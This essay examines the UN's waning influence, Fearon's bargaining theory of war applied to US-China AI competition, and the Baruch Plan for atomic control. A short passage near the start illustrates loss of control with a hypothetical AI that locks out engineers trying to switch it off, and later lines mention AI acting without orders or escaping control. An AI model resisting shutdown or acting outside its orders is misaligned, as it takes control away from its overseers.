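# The decline of United Nations influence and the dangers of AI-era geopolitics

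## What the United Nations can do and what its decline means

Allied governments founded the United Nations (UN) in 1945, in the last months of the Second World War, to prevent another such war. It now has 193 member states, which also use it to run relief operations, agree technical standards and negotiate treaties. But its standing has always depended mostly on how well it keeps the peace, and its reputation for that is very low. Several prominent diplomats, including a 2026 candidate for secretary-general, say it is drifting into irrelevance. Meanwhile the United States and China, two of the UN's most powerful members, are competing over artificial intelligence (AI).

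Governments worry most about general-purpose AI systems, which developers build by training a large model on enormous quantities of text, images and computer code. These systems can write software, analyse documents or operate a computer with little supervision. *Frontier AI* means the most capable of these models at a given time. Because developers train such a model instead of writing out its rules, they cannot fully predict what it will do. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot reliably stop. For example, a system with the job of keeping a network running might lock out the engineers who try to switch it off. Even when a system works as intended, governments worry that a rival could use it in cyberattacks or on the battlefield. Both dangers cross borders, which explains the interest in the UN. Cattafi and Peña Llanes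 (2026), in *80 Years of Structural Crisis in Multilateralism With Deep Contradictions Still Unresolved*, concede that the UN cannot regulate AI as a whole but call for a global treaty against its military use. Whether the UN could deliver anything like that depends on which part of the UN one means.

### Who can decide what

Under the United Nations Charter, its founding treaty, only the Security Council can give orders to every member state on matters of peace and security. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can require all states to cut trade, transport or diplomatic ties with the offender. If those measures would not be enough, it can turn to military force.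 The founders expected governments to sign agreements to provide the Council with troops, but none ever has, so in practice the Council authorises willing states to fight. Governments also lend the soldiers who serve as peacekeepers, and these usually deploy with the consent of the host country. In disputes that do not yet threaten the peace, the Council can do little more than investigate and make recommendations.

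Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly can discuss almost anything, including a war on which the Security Council is deadlocked, but states can ignore its policy recommendations. Its binding powers are internal, such as approving the UN's budget and deciding how much each member pays. A state that falls two full years behind on its dues normally loses its Assembly vote.

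The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and may bring any threat to peace before the Council, but has no troops and no vote, and so must rely on persuasion, mediation and publicity. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General only on the Council's recommendation, so each of the five permanent members can block a candidate. That power is in tension with the Charter's rule that the Secretary-General must not take instructions from any government.

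Specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization are more independent than the term "UN family" suggests. States created them by separate treaties, and each has its own members, budget and governing body. The UN can coordinate them and make recommendations to them, but each agency's treaty determines what it may decide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, is not formally a specialised agency but has similar independence. UN Geneva's *Iran-US accord* (2026) describes it as autonomous, with a duty to report to the Assembly and the Council. An agency of this type can keep working while the Council is paralysed. If a state defies it, its inspectors can report the violation, but only the Council can bind all states to respond. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, also relies on the Council for enforcement.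 Its judgments bind the parties, but if one side refuses to comply, the winner has to take the matter to the Council.

### Why the Council cannot act against a permanent member

A substantive Council decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting against it. This power is called the veto, though the Charter doesn't use the word. It doesn't apply to procedural questions, so no single state can keep a subject off the agenda. A Council member that is party to a dispute must also abstain when the Council is only recommending a peaceful settlement, but it doesn't have to abstain from votes on sanctions or force.

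*The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) finds about half right the common account that Stalin extracted the veto as a condition of Soviet membership. The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had given every state on its Council a veto, and Japan used its own to block a resolution condemning its 1931 invasion of Manchuria. Wartime planners wanted far fewer vetoes, but they also remembered that the US Senate had kept the United States out of the League, partly from fear that membership would oblige Americans to fight in other people's wars. A veto addressed that fear. The journalist James Reston observed in 1946 that both the Soviet government and the US Senate opposed weakening the veto, and that no group of nations could withstand such a coalition.

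The great powers disagreed about abstention. An American plan of December 1943 would have barred any party to a dispute from voting on it, including permanent members. Soviet negotiators refused, and the 1944 talks at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington ended without agreement on voting. James points out that the risks were unequal, because the Americans and British expected to have many friends on the Council and the Soviets expected none. But American support for the plan was also weakening. In January 1945 President Roosevelt worried that a quarrel between the United States and Mexico might reach a Council in which Washington had no vote. The Allied leaders settled the matter at Yalta the next month. Parties to a dispute would abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but permanent members could veto any stronger action, even in their own disputes. Time magazine compared the result to a trial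 in which any seven of the Council's then eleven members could indict a great power and any one of the Big Five could veto the verdict.

The smaller states saw what this meant and tried at San Francisco to narrow the veto and strengthen the Assembly. They mostly failed, as the University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* recounts. US State Department minutes show that when the sponsoring governments were editing their reply, China wanted to add that the veto was not a new right. It correctly noted that permanent members of the League's Council had always had one, although the League's other members had one as well.

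The UN's founders knowingly built a Security Council that could not act against its own permanent members. There was a serious argument for this, since enforcing a decision against a great power would have meant the kind of war the UN existed to prevent. Some familiar evidence of the UN's decline therefore does not show decline. When Russia vetoed Council action on its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Council failed in a way its founders had foreseen, and it would have failed in the same way in 1946.

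This defence of the Council has limits. A permanent member may veto any substantive decision, including one about a war it is not fighting, as the United States did in November 2024 when it blocked a resolution on a ceasefire in Gaza. Governments choose whether to use vetoes on behalf of friends and whether to compromise over third countries. These choices have varied a great deal since 1945, and a lasting increase in such vetoes or a lasting fall in compromise would be evidence of decline. Reforming the rules is unlikely to be the remedy, because an amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council. Governments have enlarged the Council only once, from 11 seats to 15 in 1965, and they did not change the veto.

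### Deadlock, lost support and indifference

People who say that the UN is in decline may mean that the Security Council is deadlocked, that the organisation is losing money and its members' support, or that the great powers ignore it. Chatham House's *Who will be next UN Secretary-General* lists uncertain great-power backing and unpaid fees as separate pressures. The distinction matters because these problems do not have to worsen together. The Council was deadlocked for long stretches of the Cold War, yet UN membership grew from 51 states in 1945 to 159 in 1984. A veto is also weak evidence that a government still cares about the Council, since one that ignored it would not bother to vote.

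Conflicts in which no permanent member is fighting, such as the civil wars in Sudan and Myanmar, are a better test of deadlock than the number of resolutions the Council passes. If the Council used to manage such crises and no longer can, the 1945 design does not explain the change. Gowan (2025), in *The UN Between Decline and Renewal*, reports that the Council passed 46 resolutions in 2024, the fewest since 1991, though still more than the Cold War average. But a resolution that extends a small mission for six months counts the same as one that authorises a war, and the total also falls when missions close.

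Loss of support shows up in unpaid dues, shrinking voluntary contributions and governments telling peacekeepers to leave. Formal withdrawal would be too strict a test, since by Gowan's account only Indonesia has ever left, in the 1960s, and it came back in less than two years. Mali stayed a member but forced out UN peacekeepers in 2023, and Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq and Somalia have since successfully pressed UN missions to leave or set a timetable for leaving. A government moving a job from the UN to another body is a clearer sign than budget cuts, because a government that is cutting all its foreign aid may have nothing against the UN in particular.

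A great power shows indifference to the Council by how it acts when it wants something the Council could refuse. The Toda Peace Institute's *From Reform to Reinvention* cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, which went ahead without Council authorisation. That case alone does not establish a trend, since NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and a US-led coalition invaded Iraq in 2003 without clear authority from the Council either. Great powers would be ignoring the Council more than they used to if such cases became more frequent, or if governments stopped justifying them. The Charter obliges a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Council immediately. A government that sends a weak legal argument is evading the rules, but it still thinks it owes an explanation. A government that stopped reporting would show greater indifference, as would one that broke sanctions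 it had itself voted for.

### How observers judge the decline

In a commentary reprinted by the Taipei Times (2025), Richard Haass, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, blames the UN's "slide into near-irrelevance" mainly on the return of great-power rivalry. He contrasts 1990, when the Soviet Union and China worked with the United States through the UN after Iraq seized Kuwait, with today, when Russia and China keep the UN from helping to end the war in Ukraine. The comparison is weaker than it seems because Iraq, unlike Russia, had no veto. A permanent member that invaded Kuwait could have blocked the Security Council in 1990 too. Haass's examples of North Korea's nuclear arsenal and Iran's nuclear ambitions are stronger, since the permanent members did once vote together for sanctions on both countries. He also criticises patronage in UN hiring,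 the presence of human rights abusers on human rights bodies and the United States' retreat from the organisation it did most to create.

In *Davos for Diplomats*, Haass calls the design of the Security Council a recipe for paralysis. It may well be one, but the design has barely changed in 80 years, so it cannot by itself explain the UN's decline. His main argument rests on relations among the five permanent members, which have changed. He reached much the same verdict in 2020 in *The UN's Unhappy Birthday*, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Donald Trump's second term. In both pieces he concluded that international cooperation would have to happen largely outside the UN.

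Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, told the Financial Times in August 2026 that the UN was in no immediate danger of death but faced "more of a slow death kind of thing", according to *UN Is Slowly Dying* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said the UN had made no meaningful contribution to recent crises or wars between states, and he also considered its record on social questions and climate change dismal. Russian state media had their own motives for giving the remark prominence. Grossi had motives too, since Kondratyeva (2026), in *Гросси заявил о "медленной смерти" ООН*, lists him among seven candidates for Secretary-General, and a candidate gains from describing problems he might fix. In January, the Buenos Aires Times' *Rafael Grossi* (2026) had quoted him as saying that the UN was moving into irrelevance "but it need not be so". His own agency is a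 partial exception to his assessment. In June, after the United States and Iran had reached an accord, he told reporters in Geneva that the technical work could now "start for real".

In *At 81, the UN is only just alive—as ever*, the British politician Andrew Adonis doubts that the UN ever had much influence to lose. He argues that it has never played a decisive part in restraining the superpowers since its founding in 1945. The Soviet Union boycotted it for a period in 1950, and China has dismissed its criticism for decades. Adonis sees its value in places that the superpowers do not run, where it steadies territorial conflicts, brokers settlements and delivers aid. He notes that even Trump paid off a large part of the American arrears in September 2026 to avoid losing the country's Assembly vote, which suggests that he is not completely indifferent to the UN. Adonis seems to be right about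 the superpowers, and the history of the veto supports him. But some of his own evidence points to a decline that "as ever" understates. UN peacekeepers are due to leave southern Lebanon after nearly 50 years, under American and Israeli pressure, and the United States has set up a separate "Board of Peace" to redevelop Gaza, moving that job outside the UN. Both are losses in the kind of work he values.

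Gowan, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, thinks that decline and renewal are happening together. He borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that customers of a failing firm can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Mali chose exit, while many small and middle-sized states have tried voice. In 2022 Liechtenstein persuaded the Assembly to adopt a resolution requiring it to hold a debate within ten days of every veto. In 2024 the ten elected Council members jointly proposed resolutions for the first time, both on a ceasefire in Gaza. The first passed in March, and the United States vetoed the second in November. The Gambia has taken Myanmar, and South Africa has taken Israel, to the International Court of Justice over alleged genocide.

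Gowan acknowledges that the court has had no major effect on the course of the wars brought before it, and that calls for humanitarian access often change little on the ground. His examples are good evidence that many governments still want a working UN, but they do little to show that the great powers have become easier to influence.

His Crisis Group colleague Comfort Ero puts more of the blame on those same governments. In *The UN's decline is a choice*, Ero (2026) accepts that Washington's funding cuts and the vetoes of the big three have done great damage, but asks who has stepped in to help. European governments have cut aid as well. The leaders of India and South Africa chose to skip the 2026 Assembly, though they had met at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies earlier that month. Ero also finds António Guterres, whose term as Secretary-General ends at the end of 2026,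 too absent from crisis diplomacy, and reports that diplomats fear the permanent members will pick a pliable "secretary" over a "general".

She describes this as a collective action problem, in which almost every government says it believes in the UN but too few act on that belief. That diagnosis is a little at odds with her title. In a collective action problem, each government can sensibly hold back in the hope that others will contribute, which leads to a result none of them chose. Urging governments one by one to do more is therefore unlikely to work. A group of middle powers that committed money and troops together might do better, and the Charter gives no permanent member a veto over that.

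## How international organisations affect the risk of war

Whether governments should spend money and troops on the UN depends partly on whether organisations of its kind make war less likely, which in turn depends on why wars happen. Much of the modern research on that question starts from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon points out that both sides lose lives and money in a war, yet it ends in some division of territory or influence that they could have agreed on beforehand without those losses. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two governments didn't settle, not only that one of them wanted something a war could win.

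### Why governments fail to settle

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two players who may keep $100 if they can agree how to split it. Either can instead start a war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. War is then worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls the set of such deals the bargaining range. More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the fractions a and b of the prize. If neither state likes gambling, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. This range is a + b wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

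Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal. One is that each government has private information about its own forces and its willingness to fight, and can get a better deal by exaggerating. If both players in the $100 game are sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Telling the truth may not help, because a bluffer would say the same thing. Fearon proves that, in a simple model where one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, talking beforehand does not change the risk of war if bluffing carries no penalty.

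His example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia's leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan too weak to attack. Japan's leaders had better intelligence and knew how much a decade of military reform had strengthened their army, but they had no good way to prove this to Russia. The Russians would not have believed an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

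The other reason is a *commitment problem*, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit power it will gain later. This can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have been glad to promise restraint in the Balkans if Germany agreed not to attack, but Fearon thinks such a deal would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He claims only that Germany's fear of Russia made it more willing to risk a war, not that this fear caused the First World War on its own. He also points out that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. A government that is falling behind in AI could reason the same way, even if it thought its rival had no wish to conquer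 anyone.

Fearon distinguishes this *preventive* motive from the *pre-emptive* one, which arises when whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. He compares the pre-emptive case to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice. He also allows that disputes over something indivisible, such as a throne, could in principle cause a war, though governments can usually trade money or other concessions. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are also commitment problems.

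### What a forum can supply

A *multilateral forum* is a standing body or negotiation open to many states under common rules, and a *bilateral channel* is an arrangement for direct contact between two states. Fearon's account of why bargaining fails suggests five things that a forum might provide: contact in a crisis, shared facts, agreed rules, verification, and a voice for states outside the rivalry. His article is not about either forums or channels.

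Fearon's result that talk alone is not credible applies to governments with a motive to bluff, so contact can still help when they have none. Sometimes neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to, and Fearon thinks ordinary communication should solve that problem easily. Contact should also help after an accident, such as a cyberattack that an AI system launches without orders. The accused government then wants to be believed, and it can hand over evidence. It can do this as well through a bilateral channel as through a forum, and probably faster.

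An independent body can supply facts about a government that a rival would not accept from the government itself. But the information that would persuade the rival may also help it. For example, a government that lets inspectors watch its best AI model find flaws in software might give away part of its advantage. *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom, 2004) mentions another problem, which is that a mediator who cares only about preventing a fight has a reason to distort the facts, so a biased mediator may be easier to believe. This is a difficulty for a UN Secretary-General, whose job is to be impartial and to want peace.

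Agreed rules help governments settle on a deal, because a bargaining range contains many possible deals and governments can waste years arguing over which to choose. Rules also make it easier to tell a breach from a misunderstanding. But a rule doesn't stop a state from breaking it secretly, so it usually needs *verification*, which means using inspections or other evidence to check that a party is keeping an agreement.

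A voice for other states is the hardest of the five to derive from a model with only two states. The simplest argument for it is that a war between great powers, or an AI system that escaped control, would harm many countries whose losses neither rival has much reason to consider. These countries also have markets, minerals and factories that the rivals need. If the outsiders could agree to withhold these from whichever rival broke a promise, both rivals' promises would be more credible. A bilateral channel cannot give outsiders a place in the negotiation.

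### A worked example with a sudden shift in power

A hypothetical example shows why verification matters so much when power is shifting. States A and B dispute something that yields 100 a year for ten years. If they went to war, each side would lose 10 once, and the winner would take the full yield from then on. B would win a war today with probability 0.5, but A is developing military AI that will reduce that probability to 0.2 next year.

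If B fights now, it can expect half of 1,000, minus 10, which is 490. If it waits, A can give it at most 100 this year. Next year 900 will be left to dispute, and B will have a 0.2 chance of winning a war over it, so fighting will be worth 180 minus 10, or 170. A will have no reason to offer more than that. Waiting therefore gives B at most 270, which is less than 490, so no concession A can make today will prevent the war.

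In principle, some deals would be better for both. They could split the prize evenly for ten years, which would give each 500 instead of 490. But next year A's nine remaining payments of 50 would be worth 450, while it could expect 710 from a war and could probably extract even more by threatening one. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe A's promise to go on sharing.

If a verified limit on A's military AI keeps B's chance of winning at 0.45, B's fallback next year becomes 405 minus 10, or 395. With up to 100 this year, waiting can give B as much as 495, slightly more than the 490 it could expect from war now. A would have to give up at least 95 of this year's 100, but it would still end up with 505 to 510, more than the 490 it could expect from war. A therefore gains by accepting a limit on its own strength. Fearon notes that a rising state can have this incentive, and suggests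 it may explain the old European practice of *compensation*, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains.

The danger in this example comes from how fast power shifts. If B's chance of winning a war fell from 0.5 to 0.2 over six years, by 0.05 a year, A could keep the peace each year by giving B a generous but shrinking share. A could not do so when the whole fall came at once. A useful limit might therefore only need to slow a country's military gains from AI rather than stop them.

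Fearon's own version of the model has no final year, and the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the value both states put on next year's gains relative to this year's. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so governments that care a lot about the future will fight over small shifts in power, even though people usually think patience helps cooperation.

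The example assumes that both sides know all the numbers, including how much the AI will help, which no real government does. It also assumes that they don't mind risk, that they value a gain in ten years as much as a gain today, that they can divide the prize however they like, and that war does not damage it. B has no AI programme with which to catch up. The example also sets the harm from war very low. If war did more than 400 of harm to each side, B would do better to wait, even with no limit on A's AI. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely do more harm than that, relative to almost anything they might fight over. Nuclear deterrence could therefore keep the peace through a shift in power without help from any forum. It gives less protection against sabotage or a small war whose damage a government expects to contain. It would also give less protection if AI made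 one side think it could destroy or block the other's nuclear forces.

If A were a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto any penalty for breaking the limit. B would then have to enforce the limit itself, by responding to a breach with war while it was still strong enough. Suppose the limit is meant to last, and A considers breaking it in the second year. If A complies, it can expect 505 over the nine years that remain. If it cheats and B notices only when its chance has dropped to 0.2, A can expect 705. If B notices in time and fights, A can expect 485. A would gain 200 by getting away with it and lose only 20 by being caught, so it would comply only if the chance of timely detection were above about 91%.

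Other states could change that calculation by imposing sanctions. If A lost a further 200 to sanctions whenever inspectors caught it cheating, a 48% chance of detection would be enough. I think this is a better argument for bringing many states into an AI agreement than any appeal to inclusiveness.

 It does assume that they would really cut trade with one of the largest economies in the world.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The post warns of a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops such AI, mainly because of commitment problems. In Fearon's terms, most of that risk is of preventive war, since it comes from an expected loss of power. The worry is reasonable if governments expect a sudden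 and lasting advantage, but the commitment problem is much milder if they expect rivals to catch up within months.

### Realists and institutionalists

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether organisations do any of this in practice, and two articles from the 1990s still set out the disagreement well.

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues as a realist, someone who explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power. States have no government above them, can hurt one another, and can never be certain of one another's intentions. They therefore worry about cheating and about relative gains, because a deal that benefits both sides may still be dangerous if it benefits the rival more. On this view, powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests, and the institutions mostly reflect the balance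 of power. For example, Mearsheimer agrees that NATO, the American-led military alliance, helped to prevent a third world war, but he credits the balance between the two superpowers and describes NATO as an American tool for managing it.

Mearsheimer is especially critical of collective security, the idea that all states should automatically join forces against any aggressor. Governments would have to agree on who the aggressor was, act against their own friends and fight where they had little at stake. The League of Nations faced six serious tests in the 1930s, from Japan's invasion of Manchuria to the Soviet attack on Finland, and by his count it failed them all. He says the Cold War kept the UN from ever being seriously tested in the same way.

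Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reply that Mearsheimer is attacking a claim they don't make. They accept that states are self-interested and that nobody can force great powers to obey. But they argue that self-interested states often fail to cooperate when it would benefit them, and that institutions can help by providing information, making promises more credible and picking out one acceptable deal from many. If uncertainty forces governments to plan for the worst, as realists say, Keohane and Martin think better information should be valuable to them, in military matters as much as in trade. They also ask why governments put so much money and prestige into organisations that supposedly make no difference.

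During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain wanted its partners in the European Community to maintain sanctions on Argentina. Martin's research found that the Community made this easier by letting members link sanctions to a separate argument over budget contributions, so other members could get something in return for helping Britain. The effect was real, but it occurred among allies putting pressure on a much weaker country.

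Mearsheimer wrongly expected NATO to fall apart without the Soviet threat. In the 1994 article he also thought it unlikely to expand eastward in any meaningful way, but Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999. A realist could still argue that NATO grew because the United States was powerful and wanted it to. On that view, its growth is better evidence that Mearsheimer misjudged American policy than that institutions have effects of their own.

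Mearsheimer disagrees with Keohane and Martin less about rivals such as the United States and China than their papers' titles suggest. He accepts that rivals can make deals that roughly reflect their power and satisfy their worries about cheating, citing the superpowers' arms control agreements. Keohane and Martin accept that institutions will achieve nothing between two states whose interests conflict completely, and that they do not always reduce the risk of war. American and Chinese interests conflict a great deal but not completely, since neither government would gain from an accidental war or from losing control of its own AI.

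There is still dispute over how rivals' worries about cheating are resolved. If an organisation's inspectors resolve them, the organisation has added something that the balance of power did not. But the superpowers largely monitored each other's missiles with their own satellites, without help from the UN. Satellites will be less useful for monitoring AI, because they can locate a large data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are training a weapons system or a chatbot.

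### Evidence from disputes and civil wars

Statistical studies have not settled the argument between realists and institutionalists. Boehmer and colleagues reviewed the research in 2004 and found that some studies linked shared membership of international organisations to fewer disputes between states, some linked it to more, and some found no effect. They suspected that the results differed partly because studies tended to count every organisation equally, giving a body that sets postal standards the same weight as a security alliance.

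They therefore collected data on 297 organisations and graded them by how developed their institutions were. They classed 198 as minimal, 52 as structured and 47 as interventionist. Interventionist organisations have means of influencing what members do, such as mediation or enforcement. They also used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how far each organisation's members agreed with one another. Building on an earlier study that covered 1885 to 1992, they then looked at pairs of states year by year to see which pairs got into militarised disputes. These are incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and most kill few people or none.

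States active in world affairs tend both to join more organisations and to get into more disputes, which could make membership look dangerous when it was harmless. Boehmer and colleagues therefore controlled for how involved each country was internationally. They found that organisations with a security mandate and highly developed institutions seemed to reduce disputes, while the rest did not.

That is mildly encouraging for the UN, which has both. But the method provides little evidence about the UN in particular, because nearly every state is a member and there are hardly any pairs of non-members for comparison. Wars between great powers are also so rare that a statistical pattern in disputes mostly reflects smaller states.

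The evidence on peacekeeping is much stronger. Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, estimated how missions affect the chance that a civil conflict will start, escalate, continue or return. Earlier studies had usually looked at these outcomes separately, which misses part of the benefit, since a country that avoids a war this year is also less likely to have one next year. The three researchers then used their estimates to simulate the years 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. In the most ambitious scenario, the UN spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates. Compared with no peacekeeping, this reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds and saved 150,000 lives, at about $1.3 million per life. These simulated results depend on the estimated effect holding for missions much larger than most the UN has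 sent.

Walter, Howard and Fortna (2021) reviewed the wider literature in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and reached a similarly favourable conclusion. Across many studies using different data and methods, peacekeeping was associated with less violence against civilians, fewer battle deaths and a lower chance of war returning. This record is better than the UN's reputation, which owes a lot to its failures in Rwanda and at Srebrenica in the 1990s.

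Fearon's theory helps to explain why peacekeeping might work in civil wars. Rebels who hand in their weapons can no longer punish a government that breaks its word, so they have good reason to keep fighting even when the terms are fair. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that such commitment problems may be more common within states than between them. A few thousand foreign soldiers can reassure both sides during disarmament, acting somewhat like the enforcer that is missing in Fearon's theory. Nobody could send such a force between the American and Chinese militaries. Mearsheimer, who thinks the record of peacekeeping is mixed at best, says it has no role in disputes between great powers, and the later research gives no reason to disagree with him on that point.

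Recent cuts to peacekeeping are therefore likely to cause more deaths in civil wars, but we can infer little from them about the risk of a war between the United States and China. Any link is indirect, through civil wars in which the great powers back opposite sides.

### Whether weak institutions cause conflict or result from it

If the UN weakens and wars become more common, rivalry between the great powers could have caused both. Rivals veto each other's resolutions, withhold money and avoid new commitments, and they are also more likely to arm opposite sides in a civil war. The UN's worst years would therefore tend to be violent even if it had no effect on war, so the correlation alone does not show that a weaker UN causes wars. Keohane and Martin recognise this difficulty. They argue that states create institutions to serve their interests, so they expect institutions to change when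 those interests do.

If the UN sends peacekeepers mainly to the hardest conflicts, a simple comparison will make peacekeeping look less effective than it is, just as hospitals look dangerous if one only counts the deaths in them. Walter, Howard and Fortna emphasise that missions tend to go to difficult cases, which makes the missions' favourable results more convincing. But a government that consents to host peacekeepers may already want peace, which would bias the comparison in peacekeeping's favour.

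Counts of armed conflicts cannot settle the question either. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counts a conflict as state-based if at least one side is a government and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2025), published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, uses the programme's data and reports 61 such conflicts in 36 countries in 2024, the most since the series began in 1946. The great majority were within states. About 129,000 people died in battle that year, which is very high for the period since the Cold War but well below the toll in 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was at its worst. So whether the world was becoming more violent depends on the starting year and on whether one counts conflicts or deaths.

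The number of conflicts rose steeply in the mid-2010s, partly because the Islamic State group spread to new countries and Uppsala counted its fight with each government separately. The UN had more than 100,000 uniformed peacekeepers in the field at the time, close to its all-time high, so the rise doesn't fit a simple story of UN decline. But the trend doesn't show that peacekeeping failed, because it can't show how many wars there would have been with a stronger or weaker UN.

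Keohane and Martin suggest looking for periods when political conditions changed quickly but institutions did not, or for regions that went through the same upheaval with different institutions. Both comparisons are difficult for the UN, which covers the whole world and has only one Security Council. For relations between the great powers, it is more practical to examine particular negotiations and ask what information or assurance each government got from the UN that it could not have got elsewhere.

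## Nuclear weapons and the United Nations, 1946 to 1968

The UN's first negotiation of this kind was about the atomic bomb. In January 1946, less than six months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. It asked the Commission to propose how to keep atomic energy peaceful and remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. Only the United States had the bomb, but the Soviet Union had begun a crash programme to build its own.

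### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal began as a report that consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer finished for the State Department in March 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who look to this period for lessons about governing AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the consultants did not think inspection would be enough. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have had to guess which the government intended. The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, no country would be far ahead.

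Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as the American delegate, presented a tougher version to the Commission on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the Authority begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. It would take over all dangerous activities, and license and inspect the rest, such as research reactors. Baruch argued that taking over the dangerous activities would make inspection easier, because anyone else seen running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

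Baruch also wanted agreed penalties that no permanent member could veto, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its know-how only when the whole system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, governments would first outlaw atomic weapons, then destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. The Security Council would deal with governments that broke the treaty, and the veto would still apply. In August, according to another newspaper report, *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko complained that the Americans greatly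 exaggerated the importance of inspection.

Each side asked the other to move first, and neither could credibly promise to follow, which is the commitment problem again. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the American offer to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Washington, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The survey would also have revealed the location of the Soviet programme to American bomber crews. But under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs within months and received little more than the Soviet government's word in return.

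The Soviet position shifted that autumn. In November, Foreign Minister Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days, according to documents from Stalin's files that the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether, so the concession may have been mostly for show. Holloway doesn't take Stalin's close attention to the talks as evidence that he wanted them to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe are just as sceptical about the Americans, who they think were negotiating only for propaganda by mid-1946.

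On 30 December the Commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*). By then Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote, and the main remaining dispute was over the veto on punishment. Kihss called the vote a triumph for the American plan, but the Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *international control*, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

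Baruch was probably wrong to make his final stand on the veto. Wallace, the diplomat Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it irrelevant, because the only real answer to a great power that broke the treaty was war, and other states did not need a Council vote to defend themselves. The Commission's report accepted that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence. The critics were right about war, but the veto would still have mattered for sanctions, which work better when every state has to join in.

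### Whether better design could have saved the plan

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Commission decided, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The American army was demobilising, and many American officials saw the bomb as their protection against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. Anyone who expected such a long lead had little reason to give it up to avoid an arms race.

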